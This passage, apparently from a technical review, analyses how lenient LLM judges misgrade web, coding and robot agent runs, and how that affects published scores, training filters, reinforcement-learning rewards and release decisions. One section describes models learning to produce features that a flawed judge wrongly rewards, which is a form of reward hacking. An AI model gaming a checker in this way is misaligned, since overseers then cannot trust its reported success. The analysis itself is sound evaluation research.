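The checker's advantage depends partly on the choice of tasks. Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks because code could not fully check them, for example when success depended on whether an arrow in a diagram visibly connected two boxes. The advantage also depends on a round of automated repairs, which raised the checker's agreement with the human labels from about 85% of the 120 runs to 94%. The model judge agreed with the labels on 79%.

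To find faults in the checker, Wei and colleagues ran an agent on 450 simpler tasks and compared the checker's verdicts with a language model's. The two disagreed on 159 tasks. The researchers attributed 76 of these disagreements to the checker, and their system repaired 68 of them. In one case, an agent had correctly tagged and rated three photographs, but the checker looked for the tags in the wrong database and failed four of the ten items, while the model passed all ten. Using the unrepaired checker as the reference would have wrongly counted nearly half of the disagreements as the model's errors.

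### How far do people agree?

Human labels are the usual standard for checking scripts, but people disagree too. Lù and colleagues report 89.3% agreement between annotators, measured only on the GPT-4o agent's runs on WebArena, which has 100 tasks in their benchmark. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be between 83% and 95%. The experts counted about 42% of this agent's runs as successes. If both annotators passed about that share, Cohen's kappa would be roughly 0.78.

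Two annotators who make independent mistakes would disagree on 10.7% of runs if each were wrong about 6% of the time. If all of one annotator's mistakes went in the same direction, they would shift a judge's measured bias by about 6 points. The final labels may be more accurate, because the annotators discussed ambiguous runs until they agreed and could inspect the web pages when screenshots were not enough. But agreement can't reveal mistakes that both annotators make, such as overlooking the same small button.

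Accuracy is hard to interpret when a judge agrees with a single annotator about as often as a second expert would, which is on about 90% of runs. Many of the judge's remaining "errors" may be the annotator's mistakes.

### Better labels and an honest range

A second annotator should label at least part of the audit sample without seeing the first annotator's labels or the judge's verdicts. A third person, or the two annotators together, can settle any disagreements. The share of runs on which the annotators first disagreed is worth publishing, because it shows how much the result depends on disputed labels. If they disagreed on 10% of runs, labeling all of those runs successes would give a bias 10 percentage points lower than labeling them all failures.

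Researchers can also review the runs on which the judge and the reference disagree. This takes little work and quickly finds scripts that are too strict and careless annotations. But it misses runs like the one with the Black Friday logo, where the judge and the script both passed unsupported work. If researchers correct labels only where the two disagree, every correction moves the labels closer to the judge's verdicts, and the judge will look better than it is. They should also review a random sample of the runs on which the judge and the reference agree.

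Some label errors will remain, so it is better to give bias as a range. The formula at the start of this section can be turned round:

judge's true bias = measured bias + reference's own bias

The measured bias of the Gemini 2.5 Flash judge on VisualWebArena is 26 points. If the scripts reject 8% of true successes and pass no failures, the bias is 22 points, as calculated earlier. That is the lower limit. The upper limit is 29 points, which assumes that the scripts reject no successes but pass 5% of true failures, making the agent's true success rate 44% instead of 47%. The 5% is only an assumption, chosen to allow for lucky guesses.

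| Judge | Measured bias | Range for label error | Range with sampling error added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26 | 22 to 29 | 18 to 32 |
| GPT-5 | 8 | 4 to 11 | 1 to 14 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash is clearly lenient under any of these assumptions. GPT-5 is probably lenient too, but its bias could be too small to matter. Labelling more runs in the same way would reduce the sampling error but not the range for label error. To narrow that range, researchers would have to check the reference labels on runs from the agent they are testing.

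## Does a less biased judge give better results where it is used?

A judge with lower bias on a labelled sample may not help an agent correct its work, keep failures out of a training set, or pick the best of several runs. Andrade and colleagues built a less lenient judge and tested whether agents did better under its supervision.

### Describing success before seeing the run

Self-grounded verification splits the judge's work into two calls to the same model. In the first, the model receives the task and a screenshot of the starting page, but not the run, and describes how such tasks are usually done. In the second, it receives the run, the scoring criteria and its own description, and gives a verdict. The prompt includes a warning that the description may contain points that don't apply to the case.

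The agent had to buy the cheapest "killer" deodorant but compared no prices, and the ordinary judge still passed it. The model listed seven steps from the task alone, including sorting by price, checking the packaging and paying at the checkout. A two-step judge, given this list and the run, reported that the agent had neither sorted the results nor confirmed the wording. It ruled the run a partial success, which counts as a failure.

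The next table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on VisualWebArena, with the Youden index (J) calculated from TPR and TNR.

| Version of the judge | TPR | TNR | Bias | dSkew | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge | 90 | 47 | 26 | 21 | 0.37 |
| Description and verdict in one response | 90 | 49 | 25 | 20 | 0.39 |
| Two calls with nearly the same prompt | 85 | 67 | 14 | 8 | 0.52 |
| Two calls with separate prompts | 84 | 71 | 11 | 5 | 0.55 |

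Almost all of the improvement comes from hiding the run during the first call. When the model can see the run while writing its description, the description tends to follow what the agent did. The two-step judge is stricter, but it is also better at telling success from failure, with J rising by 0.18. TPR falls by six points, but some of that drop doesn't reflect real mistakes, because the benchmark's scripts wrongly pass some runs, such as one where the agent bought the first canvas print in the search results.

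On both benchmarks, J rose for every judge the researchers tested. On VisualWebArena, bias fell by between 7 and 24 points. GPT-5's fell from 8 points to 1, but its true bias is about −3 points if the scripts still reject 8% of true successes. Weaker judges remained lenient; Llama 4 Maverick's bias on OSWorld, for example, fell only from 41 points to 35.

The description doesn't have to come from a strong model. When the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote it, bias was again 11 points. Giving the ordinary judge a web search tool instead left its bias at 29 points. The judge seems to benefit more from a standard it formed independently of the run than from additional facts.

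### Why votes and rescaled scores do less

A majority vote doesn't correct leniency, because it returns the verdict the judge gives most often on each run. In a test on 305 VisualWebArena runs, a majority vote of eight changed the bias from 27 points to 28.

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to labelled runs to convert each score into a probability of success, and the developer then chooses a cut-off. Andrade and colleagues fitted the curve on 605 labelled runs, but applying it to the judge's written confidence scores reduced bias only from 29 points to 28. The 74% of runs with scores in the top tenth of the scale moved together to between 0.5 and 0.6.

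Platt scaling worked much better on a different score, the share of eight sampled verdicts that were passes.

| Method | TPR | TNR | Bias | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 92 | 41 | 27 | 0.33 |
| Majority of eight verdicts | 93 | 40 | 28 | 0.33 |
| Platt scaling of eight verdicts | 77 | 68 | 6 | 0.45 |
| The same, with the cut-off at 0.5 | 86 | 57 | 16 | 0.43 |
| Two-step judge, one verdict | 84 | 71 | 11 | 0.55 |
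| Two-step judge, Platt scaling of eight verdicts | 79 | 78 | 1 | 0.57 |

In effect, the scaled version requires more passing verdicts than a simple majority. If the eight verdicts on a run were independent and each had the TPR and TNR in the table's first row, a rule requiring at least seven passes would pass about 87% of successes and only 10% of failures. The scaled judge passed 32% of failures, so many of its false passes must be mistakes it repeats across verdicts on the same run.

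Platt scaling therefore gave a lower bias than the two-step judge (6 points against 11), but also a lower J. It also needs eight verdicts on each new run and hundreds of labelled runs from the same kind of task. The bias depends on the cut-off too, and was 16 points with a cut-off of 0.5.

### Agents that receive feedback

In the supervision tests, the judge examined the agent's work while the agent could still change it. On VisualWebArena, it checked the work when the agent tried to stop, and if it judged the task incomplete, it sent the agent back with written comments. On OSWorld, it also checked progress every five steps.

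The robot test used a simulated arm that had to insert an L-shaped hook into a base and hang a tool on it. Every 20 time steps, the judge compared the first and latest images and could make the arm's control program replan its movements. In the two-step version, the model first predicted how the scene should look by then. There was no test without supervision, so the first figure for the robot comes from a script that signalled when each part of the task was complete.

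| Task | No judge | Ordinary judge | Two-step judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | 45% | 46% | 54% |
| OSWorld | 22% | 24% | 27% |
| Robot arm | 24% (script) | 16% | 32% |

The VisualWebArena result has the strongest evidence, with 910 tasks and three repetitions. Elsewhere the paper reports a 47% success rate for the agent without a judge, which would reduce the gain from 9 points to 7. The gain was also 7 points, from 41% to 48%, before the researchers repaired the benchmark. When they used the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash for both agent and judge, the ordinary judge made no difference and the two-step judge raised success from 36% to 40%.

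The other two results are less certain. On OSWorld, the two-step judge beat the ordinary one by about eight tasks out of 369. The robot percentages represent 12, 8 and 16 successes in 50 attempts each, and chance could explain even the largest difference, between 8 and 16.

Andrade and colleagues also traced what happened to individual VisualWebArena tasks. The ordinary judge approved failed work on 30% of all tasks, and the agent received no correction. With the two-step judge, 10% of all tasks went from failure to success after feedback, and 0.8% went from success to failure. The difference of 9.2 points matches the measured gain. An appendix gives 35% and 14% instead of 30% and 10%, and describes them as shares of the tasks that failed at first. But 55% of tasks failed at first, so 30% and 10% of all tasks would be 55% and 18% of the failed ones. The figures for all tasks are more credible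 because they also agree with the ordinary judge's false-pass rate of 53%, which implies that it approved failed work on about 29% of all tasks (53% of 55%).

Fewer false passes don't fully explain the gain. The two-step judge caught about 71% of the failures, or 39% of all tasks, and the agent repaired roughly a quarter of the failures caught. The ordinary judge caught 47% of the failures, or 26% of all tasks. If the agent had repaired the same share of those, success would have risen by about 6 points instead of one.

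The ordinary judge may have caught mainly hopeless runs, while the two-step judge also caught near misses that the agent could fix by sorting a list. The two-step judge's feedback may also have been more useful, because the model had just written a description of how to do the task. Giving the agent this description without any judge would help separate the two effects.

One experiment used Reflexion, in which the agent retries a task with notes on its last attempt. Retries raised success by up to 21 points when the benchmark's scripts supplied the verdicts, and by 10.4 points when the two-step judge did. The scripts had an advantage that no independent judge could match, because they also determined the final score.

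### Filtering runs for a training set

A developer who trains a model only on runs the judge approved needs most of those runs to be real successes. The judge's precision is the share of approved runs that are real successes, and it depends on the success rate (s) as well as on TPR and FPR.

The OSWorld agent succeeded on 22% of its tasks, so 1,000 runs would include 220 successes and 780 failures. Applying the published error rates to those runs gives the following results.

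| Judge | Successes kept | Failures kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ordinary | 213 | 289 | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, two-step | 202 | 148 | 58% |
| GPT-5, ordinary | 198 | 109 | 64% |
| GPT-5, two-step | 198 | 62 | 76% |

The ordinary Gemini judge approves 97% of the successful runs, but most of the runs it keeps are failures. The two-step version removes 141 of these failures and loses 11 successful runs. This is a net gain for the developer, but four in ten of the remaining runs would still teach the model to do something wrong.

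Dividing the successes kept by the failures kept gives a simpler rule:

successes kept / failures kept = s / (1 − s) × TPR / FPR

For a precision of 90%, this ratio must be 9. At a success rate of 22%, TPR must then be about 32 times FPR, so a judge that passes 92% of successes can pass at most about 3% of failures. At a success rate of 50%, it could pass about 10% of them. The same judge can therefore be good enough to filter a strong agent's runs but far too lenient for a weak agent's.

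The two-step method also raised precision on the VisualWebArena runs in *AgentRewardBench*, from 73% to 80% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 80% to 86% with o4-mini. Nobody trained a model on the filtered runs in these experiments, so the results show how many failures pass the filter, but not how much those failures would harm training.

### Choosing the best of several runs

Leniency matters less if the judge only has to rank runs. Suppose an agent attempts a task five times and the developer submits the best run. A judge that scores every run two points too high still puts them in the right order.

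Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) built a ranking method of this kind in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*. The judge sees two runs of the same task and rates each on a 20-level scale. The method averages all the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, instead of taking only the most likely one. It then averages over repeated evaluations and three criteria, and converts the difference between the two final scores into a probability that one run is better. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change this difference.

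The amount of bias isn't always the same, though. A judge may score polished-looking failures too high and messy-looking ones accurately, which moves the polished ones up the ranking.

Leniency is also a problem when the scale is too coarse to show small differences near the top. In one example, an agent had to speed up a database query. One run compared the new query's output with the original's on the real database, while the other made up a new database and never tested whether the two outputs matched. A judge using a 1-to-5 scale usually gave both runs the same score.

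| Scoring method | Correct run ahead | Tie | Failed run ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely rating, 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Weighted average, 1 to 5 | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Weighted average, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

Each row covers 100 evaluations of the same two runs. Weighted averages removed the ties but put the failed run ahead in 23 to 31 evaluations. If a developer broke the coarse judge's 88 ties at random, it would choose correctly 56 times on average. The finer scale is still better, but counting ties as failures exaggerates the improvement.

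On Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the coarse judge gave tied scores in 26.7% of comparisons. Averaging 16 evaluations reduced this to 5.5%. Kwok and colleagues point out that repeated evaluation reduces the variance of a score but not its bias.

Better ranking modestly improved the final results. On Terminal-Bench V2, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 83.1% of single attempts. A perfect choice among five attempts would have raised this to 92.1%. The judge's choice raised it to 86.5%, which was 38% of the possible improvement. On SWE-bench Verified, three models averaged 76.1% with one attempt each. A perfect choice among the three attempts would have raised this to 84.4%, and the judge's choice raised it to 78.2%, a quarter of the possible improvement.

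Ranking also can't show when every candidate has failed. All candidates failed on 7.9% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, and the method still submitted a run for each of those tasks. A developer who needs to know whether the chosen run is good enough still needs a pass-or-fail verdict, and the judge's leniency fully affects that verdict.

When a judge gives only yes-or-no verdicts, how well it ranks runs depends on J. A developer who uses the judge to choose between a successful run and a failed one will pick the successful run with probability (1 + J) / 2, if the judge's errors on the two runs are independent and the developer breaks ties at random. On VisualWebArena, the developer would choose correctly 68.5% of the time with the ordinary Gemini judge and 77.5% of the time with the two-step judge. A lenient judge and a strict judge with the same J would do equally well.

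### Rewards in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers or runs, a checker rewards them, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. Correct answers earn an average reward of TPR and wrong ones earn FPR, so the difference is TPR − FPR, which is J. Subtracting the group's average removes any reward that all answers receive equally, so uniform leniency cancels here too, but it still reduces J.

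Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used a mathematical model to work out what this means for training. In the model, wrong answers die out if J is positive, stay as common as they were if J is zero, and take over if J is negative. As long as J is positive, random errors change the speed of learning but not its final result. In experiments on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards, learning also changed direction at J = 0.

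The theory suggests that false fails slow learning late in training. If the checker never rejects a correct answer, the share of wrong answers eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time. With any false fails, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/t, because nearly all answers are correct by then and the random rejections obscure the training signal.

In the experiments, however, false passes did slightly more damage. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, reports that at J = 0.3, training reached a score of 14.6 when most errors were false passes and 16.0 when most were false fails, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards. When the training budget is limited, a model that learns more slowly ends up worse.

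Models can tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. In one study in the survey, reversing the rewards on 40% of questions lowered a model's final score on a set of maths problems only from 75.85% to 72.02%. But a different model collapsed with 30% reversed, even though J was still 0.4, so a positive J doesn't guarantee that training will work in practice.

The most serious problem is a false pass that the model can learn to cause. If the judge wrongly rewards some feature of an answer and the model can produce that feature, training makes the feature more common. Gupta and Joshi conclude that such errors can stall or ruin training even when they are rare at first. Measuring the error rate, bias or J before training would give little warning of this.

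Model judges are more exposed to this problem because they tend to accept too much. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) contrasts them with rule-based checkers, which often reject correct maths answers in an unexpected format. On one set of maths problems in the survey, a rule-based checker had an FPR of zero and an FNR of 10.4%, while a model judge had an FPR of 33.6% and an FNR of 16.2%. J was 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the model judge.

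A judge's J can also fall during training as the model's mistakes become harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge without reference answers whose TNR dropped from 68% to 17% as the models producing the answers got stronger. At a TNR of 17%, J is positive only if the judge passes more than 83% of correct answers. Most of this research concerns single answers to maths and coding problems, and there is more for a judge to miss in an agent run.

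### When fewer false passes cost too much

The next table compares the two Gemini judges on VisualWebArena with a hypothetical strict judge that passes 60% of successes and 5% of failures. The success rate is 47%. The first two bias figures are published, and the other results follow from TPR and TNR.

| Use of the verdicts | Measure that matters | Ordinary | Two-step | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
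| Publishing a success rate | Bias | +26 | +11 | −16 |
| Filtering training data | Precision | 60% | 72% | 91% |
| Ranking two runs | (1 + J) / 2 | 68.5% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | J | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Feedback: failures caught | TNR | 47% | 71% | 95% |
| Feedback: successes rejected | FNR | 10% | 16% | 40% |

The strict judge has a larger bias than the two-step judge, but it is by far the best filter for training data. It throws away 40% of good runs, which a developer can often replace by collecting more. Replacing them is harder if the judge mostly rejects successes on difficult tasks. In the survey by Gupta and Joshi, the judge without reference answers rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A training set filtered this way would contain few examples of the work the model most needs to learn.

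When the judge's verdict is fed back to the agent, the harm from a false fail depends on what the agent does next. On VisualWebArena, the agent spoiled only about one in nine of the successes that the two-step judge wrongly rejected. At that rate, and with a quarter of the caught failures repaired, supervision would help any agent with a success rate below about 91%. If the agent spoiled half of those successes instead, supervision would start to do harm at a success rate of about 69%. An agent whose actions are hard to undo, such as deleting files or sending messages, could easily spoil half of them.

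Even the two-step method can make a published score less accurate. Compared with the ordinary judge, it makes 24 fewer false passes per 100 failures but six more false fails per 100 successes. If those rates stayed the same for better agents, its bias would be larger in magnitude than the ordinary judge's for agents that succeed more than about 76% of the time. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, the ordinary judge would understate the success rate by about 4 points and the two-step judge by about 12.

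## Can a judged success rate be corrected, and does the correction hold for the next agent?

A developer who knows how often a judge passes failed runs and rejects successful ones can use simple algebra to calculate the agent's success rate from the judged rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It works for the agent whose runs were used to measure the judge's error rates. If the developer applies the same correction to the next version of that agent, the corrected rate can be less accurate than the uncorrected one.

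### Working back from the judged rate

As shown earlier, the judged rate equals FPR + J × s. Subtracting FPR and dividing by J gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

s = (judged rate − FPR) / J

Suppose a judge passes 65% of an agent's runs, and an audit shows that its TPR is 90% and its FPR is 40%. J is then 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, and

s = (0.65 − 0.40) / 0.50 = 0.50

The agent succeeded on half of its runs. In every 100 runs, the judge passed 45 of the 50 successes and 20 of the 50 failures, for a total of 65 passed runs.

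The correction shows that about 20 of the 65 passes are false, but not which ones. It can therefore improve a published score, but not a training filter or the feedback an agent receives, because those depend on individual verdicts.

The audited runs don't need the same success rate as the new ones, because TPR is computed only from successes and FPR only from failures. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains accurate when the success rate changes, as long as the judge still passes the same share of successes and of failures. If those shares change, the formula can give impossible answers. With the rates above, a judged success rate of 35% would be corrected to −10%. Software that replaces such a value with zero hides a sign that the error rates may not fit the new runs.

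### Why a weak judge gives a wide interval

TPR and FPR come from a limited number of labelled runs, so they are uncertain too. The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend includes this uncertainty:

variance of s = [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − s)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + s² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / J²

Here q is the judged rate, n is the number of new runs with a verdict, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled failures and successes. The three terms in the square brackets are the uncertainty in the judged rate, in FPR and in TPR. As with bias, the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side. Lee and colleagues also add one correct and one wrong verdict to each labelled group before calculating, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples but hardly changes the figures below.

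The division by J² makes the corrected success rate less precise when the judge is weak. The next table assumes a true success rate of 50%, verdicts on 1,000 new runs, and an audit of 100 successes and 100 failures.

| TPR | FPR | J | 95% interval, on either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 6.5 points |
| 90% | 40% | 0.50 | 12.7 points |
| 90% | 70% | 0.20 | 29.6 points |

For the judge with a J of 0.50, unlimited verdicts would narrow the interval only from 12.7 points on either side to 11.3, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the audit. Labelling more failures than successes would make FPR, the less certain rate, more precise, but would narrow the original interval only to 12.4 points.

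A developer with 200 labels could also ignore the judge and count the successes among 200 randomly chosen, labelled runs. This gives an interval of ±6.9 points, much narrower than that of the corrected score from the judge with a J of 0.50. Lee and colleagues calculated that if TPR and TNR are equal and half the runs succeed, a judge is worth using only when J is above 0.71, even if its verdicts cost nothing.

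Few judges are that good. Lee and colleagues estimated the error rates of seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. For all seven, human labels alone would have given a narrower interval, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer to the threshold. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even GPT-4.1 mini met it. Of the judges of agent runs described earlier, GPT-5 had a TPR of 86% and a TNR of 78%, so its J was 0.64. By the same formula, a judge with those rates would give a wider interval than human labels alone at any success rate.

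### Combining verdicts with an audit of the same agent

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the audit only to measure the judge. It ignores how many of the audited runs succeeded, which is valuable information if they are a random sample of the runs the developer wants to score. A method called prediction-powered inference starts from that number and uses the verdicts to adjust it:

estimate = success rate in the audit + λ × (judged rate on all runs − judged rate in the audit)

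Suppose 52% of the 200 audited runs succeeded. The judge passed 68% of them, compared with 65% of all runs. The audit probably happened to include slightly too many runs that look successful, so the estimate should be lower than 52%. The original method subtracts the full 3-point difference (a weight λ of 1), which gives 49%. A later version, PPI++, chooses the weight that gives the narrowest interval. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives this weight as about s(1 − s)J / (q(1 − q)) when there are many verdicts. For this judge the weight is 0.55 and the estimate is 50.4%.

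This method doesn't divide by J. If the judge is useless, J and the weight are both zero, and the developer just gets the audit's result. The table below compares the methods for the judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 40%, again with a true success rate of 50%, 1,000 judged runs and 200 labels.

| Method | Average estimate | 95% interval, on either side |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected judged rate | 65% | 3.0 points |
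| Rogan–Gladen correction | 50% | 12.7 points |
| 200 labels without the judge | 50% | 6.9 points |
| PPI++ | 50% | 6.1 points |

The uncorrected rate has the narrowest interval and is the only one that is wrong on average.

PPI++ improves only slightly on the labels alone, and the correlation ρ between verdicts and labels limits how much any judge can help. Even with unlimited verdicts, each label is worth at most 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels used alone. For the judge in the table, ρ is 0.52, so 200 labels are worth at most about 276. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) credits Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) with using this formula to bound how much labeling a model judge can save. Their paper, *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, is subtitled "LLM as Judge won't beat twice the data". Doubling the value of the labels would require a ρ of 0.71.

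Prediction-powered inference can also be wrong when the success rate has changed since the audit. Suppose the audit comes from an older batch of runs, of which 70% succeeded, while only 50% of the new runs did. The judge would pass 75% of the older batch and 65% of the new runs. With a weight of 1, the estimate would be 70 + (65 − 75) = 60%, which is 10 points too high. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 50%. Lee and colleagues prefer it mainly because it allows a developer to reuse an audit after the success rate has changed, provided the judge's error rates have stayed the same.

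### When the error rates change

A judge's error is differential if its rate depends on which agent produced the run. Suppose a developer releases a new version of the agent in the example. It also succeeds 50% of the time, but its failures look more convincing, so the judge passes 50% of them instead of 40%. The judged rate is now 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 70%, five points higher than before, although the true rate hasn't changed. If the developer corrects the new score with the old error rates, the result is (0.70 − 0.40) / 0.50 = 60%, so the correction increases the false gain from five points to ten.

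The general result follows from the formula for the judged rate. Let δ be the change in the judged rate that comes only from the change in the judge's error rates:

δ = (change in TPR) × s + (change in FPR) × (1 − s)

where s is the new version's true success rate. The new judged rate is then FPR + J × s + δ, with FPR and J measured on the old version. Subtracting the old FPR and dividing by the old J gives

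corrected rate = s + δ / J

In the example, δ is 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05 and J is 0.50, so the corrected rate is ten points too high.

When error rates don't change, dividing by J also restores the true gap between two agents, which the judge shrinks. Whether correcting helps or hurts a developer depends on how large the true gap is compared with δ. In the next table, the old version has a success rate of 50%, and TPR is always 90%.

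| New version's success rate | FPR on new version | True gain | Judged gain | Gain after correction with old rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | +20 | +10 | +20 |
| 70% | 50% | +20 | +13 | +26 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| 45% | 50% | −5 | +3 | +6 |

The corrected gain is about as accurate as the judged one when the improvement is large and there is some differential error. It is less accurate than the judged gain when the two versions are nearly equal in quality, which is the usual case in a release decision. Correction also can't show that a version has become worse when the judged gain is positive, because it only divides that gain by J.

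The effect could be large for web agents. In data from Andrade and colleagues, a Gemini 2.5 Flash judge passed 37% of the failures of an agent with a 33% success rate, and 53% of the failures of an agent with a 47% success rate. If the judge's TPR were 90% for both agents, their judged success rates would differ by 16 points, close to the true gap of 14. Correcting both rates with the weaker agent's error rates would widen the gap to 30 points.

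### Twenty upgrades of coding agents

Li tested how often this happens with real releases. The 35 agents were public entries to SWE-bench Verified, all built on mini-SWE-agent, a simple program that lets a language model work through a command line. Before collecting any verdicts, Li chose 20 pairs of successive versions. Twelve were upgrades to a newer model, and the other eight involved changes such as more reasoning effort or new surrounding software. For each of 250 issues, the judges saw the problem report and the agent's patch and decided whether the patch solved the problem. The reference labels came from the projects' own tests, which the judges didn't see.

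| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5 mini | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median FPR across the 35 agents | 65.7% | 66.0% | 40.0% |
| Lowest and highest FPR | 7.5% and 95.0% | 9.5% and 90.0% | 2.0% and 69.0% |
| Median FNR | 9.6% | 13.1% | 22.2% |
| Pairs with detectable differential error | 12 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Average error in the judged gain | 3.3 points | 2.9 points | 5.1 points |
| The same, after correction with old rates | 20.3 points | 21.8 points | 16.5 points |

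Of the 60 comparisons (three judges on 20 pairs each), 32 showed differential error. Li's simulations suggest that only about 1% would have shown it if the judges had treated all agents alike.

FPR can differ between agents simply because they fail on different issues. Li therefore also compared failed patches for the same issue. On average, the judges passed failed patches from the stronger half of agents 21 to 26 points more often than those from the weaker half. The rank correlation between an agent's success rate and this measure of false passes averaged 0.82. The judges also recognised good patches from stronger agents more often, but false passes rose faster, so J was lower for stronger agents. This is stronger evidence than the similar finding for web agents, because comparing patches for the same issue removes differences in task difficulty.

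Li also tested two possible explanations. The first was that strong agents produce more near misses. If so, judges might pass more failed patches on issues that other agents had solved, because a solution was within reach. Li had found that pattern among the web agents in *AgentRewardBench*, but the coding agents showed the opposite. Judges were 38 to 48 points less likely to pass failed patches on issues that all the other agents had solved than on issues that none had. The second was that agents persuade judges with a confident closing message. In a randomised test, adding the agent's final message to the patch changed the rate of false passes by between −1.5 and +0.6 points, which is consistent with no effect. The cause is therefore still unknown.

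In eight of the 60 comparisons, a developer who relied on the judge would have declared an upgrade that the tests could not establish. In one of these, the agent's developers moved Claude Sonnet 4.5 to a higher effort setting and a newer version of mini-SWE-agent. The success rate changed by −0.4 points according to the tests (interval −5.2 to +4.4), but rose by 8.0 points according to GPT-5 mini and 9.6 points according to GPT-6 Sol. Both gains were statistically significant.

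The new versions may still have been better in these eight cases. In six of them, the new version also did better on the tests, but not by enough to rule out chance. The judges missed three improvements that the tests established, but they never reported a significant change in the wrong direction. They also ranked all 35 agents in roughly the right order. In this experiment, relying on the judges was more likely to create false confidence about small differences than to lead someone to choose a clearly worse agent.

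Correcting with old error rates did much more harm. When Li corrected each new version's score with the rates measured on its predecessor, the average error in the gain rose from 3.8 points to 19.5, and 59 of the 60 comparisons became less accurate. In 35% of the comparisons, the corrected score fell below 0% or above 100%, so Li replaced it with the nearest limit. The judges' median J on these pairs was only between 0.19 and 0.38. The differential part of the error averaged 6.8 points, and dividing that by a J of 0.3 gives about 23 points, so the formula roughly predicts the error Li observed.

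Some of the increase would have occurred even without differential error, because dividing by a small J also magnifies random error in the audit. In simulations of judges that treated all agents alike, using old rates multiplied the average error by about 1.7, compared with 5.2 for the real judges.

### How far can these results be trusted?

As with the web benchmarks, faulty tests could make the judges seem more lenient towards stronger agents. To check this, Li gave 489 patches to another model, GPT-5.5, along with the maintainers' solution and their changes to the tests. GPT-5.5 did not see the test results or the judges' verdicts.

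| Patches in the sample | GPT-5.5 disagreed with the tests |
|---|---|
| Failed the tests, but most judges passed them | 41 of 175 (23%) |
| Passed the tests, but most judges failed them | 86 of 175 (49%) |
| Failed the tests, and all judges agreed | 2 of 69 (3%) |
| Passed the tests, and all judges agreed | 2 of 70 (3%) |

Many of the judges' apparent errors, especially false fails, may therefore be errors in the tests. But GPT-5.5 disputed the failed patches of strong agents no more often than those of weak ones, so this check gives no evidence that faulty tests explain the rise in false passes. Adjusting for the disputed labels lowered the judges' average FPR by only two to four points. The check is also limited because GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes as the judges. Li has prepared the same 489 patches for two human reviewers, who have not yet labelled any.

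A follow-up used eight entries built on OpenHands, a different program for coding agents. The same judges again passed more of the stronger agents' failed patches, and the correlation averaged 0.94, so the pattern is probably not specific to mini-SWE-agent. However, the follow-up used the same 250 issues and did not test version pairs or the reuse of old error rates.

The study is a preprint by a single author, and its code and plan are in a private repository, so outsiders can't reproduce the results or confirm that the plan came before the data. Li discloses that GPT-6 Sol, one of the judges, helped substantially with the design, analysis and writing. The judges were given only patches, and a judge that could execute code or read the whole run might make different errors.

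An outage stopped the planned fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, after it had judged 87% of the patches. On those patches, it also showed differential error in seven of the 20 pairs, but correction with old rates raised its average error only from 3.5 points to 5.2. Correction with old rates therefore increased the error for all four judges, though the fivefold increase may not apply to a better judge.

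### A judge that preferred the weaker agent

Li found a more serious failure in τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer-service requests by talking to a customer and changing records in a database. A script checks the database's final state. By that check, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 71% of retail tasks and GPT-4o on 62%. Three judges also put Claude ahead, although they exaggerated the gap. With GPT-6 Sol as the judge, GPT-4o came out 17.8 points ahead, with an interval from 11.8 to 24.1, so a developer who trusted that result would have confidently chosen the weaker agent.

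The policy for these agents forbids calling a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule about seven times in an average successful retail conversation, whereas most of GPT-4o's successful conversations never broke it. The script does not check for this, but the judge was asked whether the agent had followed the policy. As the judge, GPT-6 Sol rejected 350 of Claude's successful conversations and mentioned the rule in 32% of its explanations, while it rejected 236 of GPT-4o's and never mentioned the rule.

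GPT-6 Sol was arguably right about the policy. GPT-6 Sol and the script measured different things, and that difference, combined with one agent's habit, produced differential error. No correction can settle which standard a developer should use. Old error rates would not have helped with either standard, because they would have come from an agent without the habit. When Li corrected each agent's retail scores with the other agent's error rates, the average error was 46 points.

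Combining judges helped in this case because their errors were in different directions. When Li required three of the four judges to pass a conversation, the error in the retail gap fell to 0.5 points. On the coding tasks, all the judges favoured stronger agents, and a majority vote left an average error of 4.3 points, slightly worse than the 3.8 points for single judges.

### Auditing both versions

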